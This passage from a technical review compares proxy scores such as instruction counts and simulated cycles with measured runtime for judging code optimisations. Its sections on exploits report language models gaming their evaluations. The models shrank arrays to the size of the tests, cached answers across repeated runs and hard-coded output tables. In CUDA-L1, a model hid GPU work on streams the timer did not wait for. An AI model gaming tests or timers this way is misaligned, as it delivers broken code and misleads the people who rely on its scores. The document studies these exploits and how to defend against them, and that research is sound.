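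The weights in a proxy for code optimisation depend on a similar assumption. If researchers fit the weights to ordinary programs, an optimiser will change the mix of instructions by removing instructions with high weights. The survey *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) recommends treating gas prices as estimates to correct regularly from measurements, rather than as constants.

### Smaller arrays and stored answers

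Language models have exploited weaknesses in the tests that accompany a speed score. Shypula and colleagues examined 120 edits by PIE's best model and found that in 10 of them the speedup came from smaller constants for array sizes. They warn that these speedups "may be considered spurious".

Suppose a contest problem allows up to 100,000 numbers, and a program first fills an array of that size with zeros. If the largest test has 1,000 numbers, a model can shrink the array to 1,000 elements and save 99% of that work. The new program passes every test, but with a larger input it would write past the end of the array and could crash or give a wrong answer.

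The researchers attribute the problem to incomplete tests, not to gem5. The smaller array would probably save time on a real processor too, so timing the same tests on hardware would not reveal the fault, but adding a test with the largest allowed input would.

Feng and colleagues found two similar exploits while training a model to lower instruction counts. Their evaluation script warmed up each program, ran it several times in the same environment, and averaged the counts. The model learned to add a cache that stored the result of each call, so later runs with the same input only looked up the answer.

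Averaging is useful for noisy timings, but instruction counts vary so little that one run would usually have been enough. Averaging over repeated runs had instead introduced a systematic error. Starting each run in a fresh process would prevent this, because the cache would be empty.

The exploit can also weaken the reward for real improvements, because Feng and colleagues scale down a group's rewards if the best would exceed 2 points. Suppose one correct program executes 10 million instructions and a second executes 5 million. The second earns 1.69 points. If a third program uses stored answers and executes only 1,000 instructions, it earns 2 points, and scaling cuts the second program's reward to 1.08.

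In the second exploit, the model wrote the answers into the program. One solution for calculating Fibonacci numbers was just a table of the first 31 values. It passed the available tests but could not handle any larger input.

A search can discard a genuine program in favour of a table of stored outputs. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent had to write a C compiler and could see some of the tests. At one point it had a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search instead selected a 2,900-line table that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The score was the share of tests passed, not speed, but the selection worked in the same way.

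### Fixed errors in clock time

Rewards based on measured time can also have systematic errors. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to speed up GPU programs. A GPU can process several queues of commands, called streams, at once. The benchmark timed only the main stream, so the model learned to put work on other streams, and the timer stopped before that work had finished.

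Of 250 generated programs, 82 ran work on streams that the timer did not wait for, and the set appeared to run 18 times as fast overall. Repeating the timings could not have exposed the error, because the timer missed the same work on every run. The researchers corrected it by making the timer wait for every stream. Their final model reached a mean speedup of 3.12× and a median of 1.42×.

The model's other exploits included programs that reduced the size of the task and programs that stored results between runs, much like those of Feng and colleagues' model. Users of the released code found another exploit, in which a program returned an object that postponed the calculation until the correctness check, after the timer had stopped. Li and colleagues responded with stricter checks and a limit on how much any single high score could influence training.

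More search can widen the gap between a proxy and the real goal. In an earlier study included in *SpecBench*, agents rewrote 43 pieces of GPU code to run faster in isolation. The researchers then put the rewritten code into complete neural-network training programs and measured whether those ran faster. The gap between the share of tasks that improved in isolation and the share that improved in the training programs grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

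Zhao and colleagues count every improvement that appears in isolation but not in real use as reward hacking, which probably overstates the amount of exploitation. If a piece of code takes 5% of the total running time, making it twice as fast speeds up the whole program by only 2.6%. Timing noise or a small slowdown elsewhere could hide that gain, even though the code is faster. Still, the growing gap between isolated and real-use improvements shows that further progress on the isolated score brought less and less benefit to the complete programs.

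### How much models exploit the proxies themselves

Most of these documented exploits by language models involve tests or measuring scripts, and many, such as using smaller arrays or stored answers, would work equally well if the score were measured runtime. A program that instead exploited how a proxy counts instructions or cycles would be correct on every input and would reproduce its improved score on every rerun, but it would run no faster on hardware, or would run slower.

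Superoptimisers provide some evidence of this. For example, Minotaur made some libYUV programs slower. The nearest evidence for language models comes from Feng and colleagues. Their model gained more on a benchmark scored by instruction count than on one scored by time, but the benchmarks contain different problems. A controlled test would train one copy of a model on instruction counts or simulated cycles and another on measured time, then time both copies' programs on the same hardware.

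Given how selection and training work, this exploitation is therefore likely, but researchers have measured little of it. It probably also depends on the programming language. A model that writes Python has little control over individual machine instructions, but it can still replace calculation with large tables that cause cache misses, or pass work to a process that the proxy does not count. A model that writes assembly can choose every instruction, so it has far more chances to find one whose runtime the proxy estimates wrongly.

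## Combining a proxy with measurements on real hardware

A search that keeps the best proxy score also keeps some of the proxy's errors. Timing every candidate would avoid them, but it often takes too long. An optimiser can combine the two by using the proxy as a filter and the clock as the judge:

1. Score every correct candidate with the proxy.
2. Keep the *n* candidates with the best scores.
3. Time these and the original program many times on the target hardware, alternating between them.
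4. Accept a candidate only if it beats the original by more than the measured noise.

STOKE combines a proxy with measurement on a small scale by timing every rewrite whose cost is within 20% of the lowest. *Finding Fast Filters* (Ma, Adams and Ragan-Kelley, 2026) does so on a much larger scale, in a search for fast ways to approximate image and audio filters, such as blurs. The researchers used a cost model to estimate the speed of 150,000 designs, then compiled and timed only the 2,500 most promising. Accurate timing needs a machine that runs nothing else, and they had few of those. Because the search used the cost model, everything except the timing could run on ordinary shared computers.

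The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with measured speed for one-dimensional filters and 0.97 for two-dimensional ones. But a high correlation does not guarantee that a proxy screens candidates well. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), for example, describes a system that searches for reinforcement learning algorithms by giving about 230 candidates a short test, about 18 a longer one and about 5 the full test. Each search takes about 87 GPU-hours, compared with about 1,330 for testing every candidate in full. Scores on the short test had a correlation of 0.73 with final scores, but, as with COFFE, much of that correlation came from differences in scale between tasks.

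### How many candidates to time

A larger *n* costs more timing but makes it less likely that the filter discards the best candidate. Suppose a search produces 1,000 correct programs whose real running times have a standard deviation of 5%, and the proxy's errors are independent and equally large. The fastest program then takes about 16% less time than the average one. If each program needs 30 runs of two seconds, timing it takes a minute. For normal distributions and accurate timings, the results are roughly:

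| Programs timed (*n*) | Timing cost | Chance of including the fastest | Time saved by the best one timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 minute | 14% | 11% |
| 10 | 10 minutes | 48% | 15% |
| 50 | 50 minutes | 81% | 16% |
| 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 91% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 100% | 16% |

The figure for *n* = 100 comes from comparing the fastest program with the cutoff. Proxy scores vary because of both real differences and errors, so their standard deviation is √(5² + 5²) = 7.1%, and the cutoff for the best 100 is 1.28 × 7.1% = 9.1% below average. The fastest program's true time is about 16.2% below average, so it misses the cutoff only if the proxy overestimates its time by more than 7.1 percentage points, or 1.4 standard deviations of the proxy's error. This happens about 8% of the time. Allowing for variation in how fast the fastest program is raises the risk to about 9%.

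Timing the proxy's ten highest-ranked programs, instead of taking only its top-ranked one, captures most of the available gain. Timing all 1,000 takes 16 hours longer than timing 50 and yields almost no further gain. A less accurate proxy needs a larger *n*. If its errors were 10% instead of 5%, the chance of keeping the fastest program at *n* = 100 would fall from 91% to about 57%.

The calculation does not apply if the proxy's errors depend on the kind of change. A multi-threaded program has a slightly worse instruction count than a single-threaded one, even if it runs eight times as fast. If a search produces hundreds of single-threaded candidates, the multi-threaded one may rank too low to be timed on real hardware.

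### Timing the finalists

Alternating runs of the original and candidate programs keeps gradual changes in the machine from biasing the comparison. Suppose the processor heats up and becomes 4% slower halfway through a test. If all the original's runs came first, the candidate would appear 4% slower than it is. If the runs alternate, the slowdown affects both programs about equally.

Koch, Heisterberg and colleagues (2026), in *AdapBench*, describe a system that compares two versions of a program on noisy cloud machines. It runs both versions in the same environment and shuffles the order of its benchmarks. For each pair of times, *s*₁ and *s*₂, it calculates:

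*d* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) ÷ (*s*₁ + *s*₂)

If something on the machine slows both runs by 5%, their relative difference *d* stays the same. The system reports a change only if the confidence interval for the average *d* lies entirely outside a band of ±3%. An interval from 4% to 8% faster would pass, but one from 1% to 8% faster would not. A researcher can set the band's width for a particular machine by timing the original program against a copy of itself.

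Stopping as soon as a difference looks significant would save time, but with an ordinary statistical test, each extra look at the data increases the chance of a false positive. Koch and colleagues use a method that allows repeated looks, in which the software places imaginary bets against the hypothesis that the difference is within 3%. If the hypothesis is true, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance that they ever multiply the starting stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20. A large enough profit at any point is therefore good evidence that the difference exceeds 3%.

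In one case, the test needed only 108 of the 1,490 planned measurements for a change of 7.9%. It could not stop early for a change of 3.2%, which was too close to the edge of the band. On eight Java projects, the system found 90% of the changes in 42% less time than the best schedule that gave every benchmark equal time.

Choosing among several finalists brings back the problem of lucky timings. Suppose a test wrongly accepts 1 in 40 programs that are no faster than the original. With 50 such finalists and independent errors, the chance of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.975⁵⁰, or about 72%. The optimiser should therefore time the winner again and base the final decision only on the new runs. It should also relink the program in several orders to rule out a lucky memory layout.

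The finalists also need to be timed on demanding inputs. Le and colleagues used language models to write heavier tests for 1,345 tasks on which the original tests had shown no significant difference between an ordinary solution and a supposedly faster one. The new tests revealed a significant speedup on about a quarter of these tasks. An optimiser using the old tests would have rejected these improvements, even after 30 careful runs of each program.

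### Matching the metric to the change

The best filter depends on what the edit changes. The table suggests a filter and a final measurement for common cases.

| Change | Filter | Final measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Small edit to a single-threaded function | Instruction count | Time for the function in a loop, or for a batch of edits |
| Different instructions in a short loop | Cycle predictor such as uiCA | Time for the loop |
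| Different order of memory accesses | Simulated cycles, including caches | Time on full-size inputs |
| Work split between threads | One timed run | Repeated runs on the intended number of cores |
| File or network access | One timed run | Repeated runs of the whole program |
| Work moved to a GPU | One timed run | Repeated runs that wait for the GPU to finish |

A developer can time edits in batches when they are too small to time individually. A 0.1% saving in instructions will be too small to distinguish from timing noise, but 50 such edits together should save about 5% of the running time if cycles per instruction stays the same. If the program is no faster with the whole batch applied, the developer can time smaller groups of edits to find out why.

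A single timed run is a rough filter, but it includes the work that instruction counts and simulators leave out. *PerfCodeBench* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this filter when testing language models on 1,854 optimisation tasks, many involving parallel code or GPUs. It runs every program once, then repeats the measurement only for programs that are correct and promising. It runs fewer GPU tasks at a time than ordinary ones, because GPU tasks compete for the same devices.

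CodSpeed, a benchmarking service for software projects, offers simulation and wall-clock timing. It recommends simulation by default, and wall-clock timing for benchmarks that read or write files, use a network or run for more than five seconds. Its simulated score adds a penalty for cache misses to the instruction count. According to CodSpeed's *CPU Simulation Instrument*, the score excludes system calls, but the service records the real time they take and shows it separately. A developer can therefore see when an edit has moved work into the operating system.

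The developers of uv, a tool for installing Python packages, used only the simulated score until 2025, when they added wall-clock timing alongside it. uv's *Use codspeed runner for wall time benchmarking* explains that the simulation left out memory allocation and input/output, which matter for a program that downloads and unpacks files.

Researchers can also build a proxy for one kind of program. Ma and colleagues rejected the usual measure for filters, the number of arithmetic operations, because some filters need each result before they can calculate the next. A simple version of one such filter reached only 0.8% of a modern processor's peak arithmetic speed. Their cost model could be accurate partly because it covered only filters built from a few known parts and compiled in a known way, an advantage that a general-purpose optimiser lacks.

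### Checking the proxy during a search

Three further checks can show where a proxy is going wrong.

An optimiser that uses gem5 can require an edit to be faster on two or three simulated processors with different caches and instruction timings. This would reject edits that help only with one cache size, but it would not detect an error that all the configurations share.

Hardware counters can record cycles per instruction (CPI) and cache misses alongside the instruction count. In *What is perf.rust-lang.org measuring and why is "instructions:u" the default?*, one participant argued that instructions and cache misses together would give a good picture of how the compiler behaves. An edit that reduces the instruction count by 20% saves cycles only if CPI rises by less than 25%, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. A rise in both CPI and cache misses suggests that the program now spends more time waiting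 for memory. If CPI rises but cache misses do not, the cause may be slower instructions or longer chains of dependent instructions.

Timing a random sample of accepted edits on hardware measures the proxy's error on the code that the search selects, which may be much larger than its error on ordinary code. If 10 of 50 sampled edits don't make the code faster, the best estimate is that 20% of all accepted edits don't either, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%. Repeating the test later in the search can show whether that share is growing.

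The edits timed on real hardware have to be a random sample, because timing only those with the highest scores would reveal little about the many with small gains. They also have to come from the search. The comparison of 20 PIE pairs on a Xeon used programs written by people, so it could not show how much a model had exploited gem5. Researchers would also have to time some of the edits the proxy rejects to find any good ones among them.

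### The case for deterministic scores

A deterministic score lets laboratories compare results without owning the same computer. If two groups use the same compiled programs, inputs and simulator, they should get the same cycle count. A laboratory can also check an old result years later if it has kept the software. That condition is strict. SQLite's series of measurements, for example, ended when the machine that produced it was no longer available.

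Deterministic scores can also detect changes too small to time. The 1.5% spread in Python Speed's timings is enough to hide a slowdown of 0.5%. Ten such slowdowns would make a program 5% slower, even if timing tests missed each one. An instruction count could reveal each slowdown when a developer introduced it, if it came from extra instructions.

The third advantage is that simulation does not require the target hardware. A laboratory can run thousands of simulations at once on busy shared machines, whereas timing the same candidates on one quiet computer would mean running them one after another. It can also optimise code for a processor that does not exist yet.

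### The case for timing alone

Users care about running time, so measuring it directly avoids the question of how well a proxy tracks it. A developer of Mozilla's JavaScript engine wrote in an early blog post that "the best metric for speed comparisons is always execution time". The developer often counted instructions anyway, because one of the main test suites took less than 0.7 seconds and timing noise could be larger than the differences being measured.

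Longer tests and dedicated machines have weakened that objection. *SWE-Opt* (2026) collects 102 optimisations that experts made to real software projects. In tests designed to account for noise, 93.1% of them gave a reproducible improvement in running time. The average speedup was 15.48×, so this result is weak evidence about edits that save 1%.

Training can also tolerate some noise. When Chambon and colleagues tested their methods with a degraded timing service, the most robust settings still scored roughly two to three times as high as training that rewarded only correctness. A group with a good timing service and large expected speedups may therefore not need a proxy, and leaving it out removes a source of systematic errors that training could exploit.

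A deterministic score is better than measured runtime for searching through many candidates and for catching small slowdowns. But any claim of a speedup on real hardware needs measured runtime.

### Reporting both

Some recent projects report more than one measure. *SysLLMatic* (2025), a system that uses language models to optimise software, reports running time, processor cycles from hardware counters, memory use and, where it applies, throughput. Its cycle counts are measured on a real processor, so they can vary between runs, but they can help separate time spent computing from time spent waiting. Yang and colleagues reported both instruction counts and times for the same edits, so readers can see where the two measures rank models differently.
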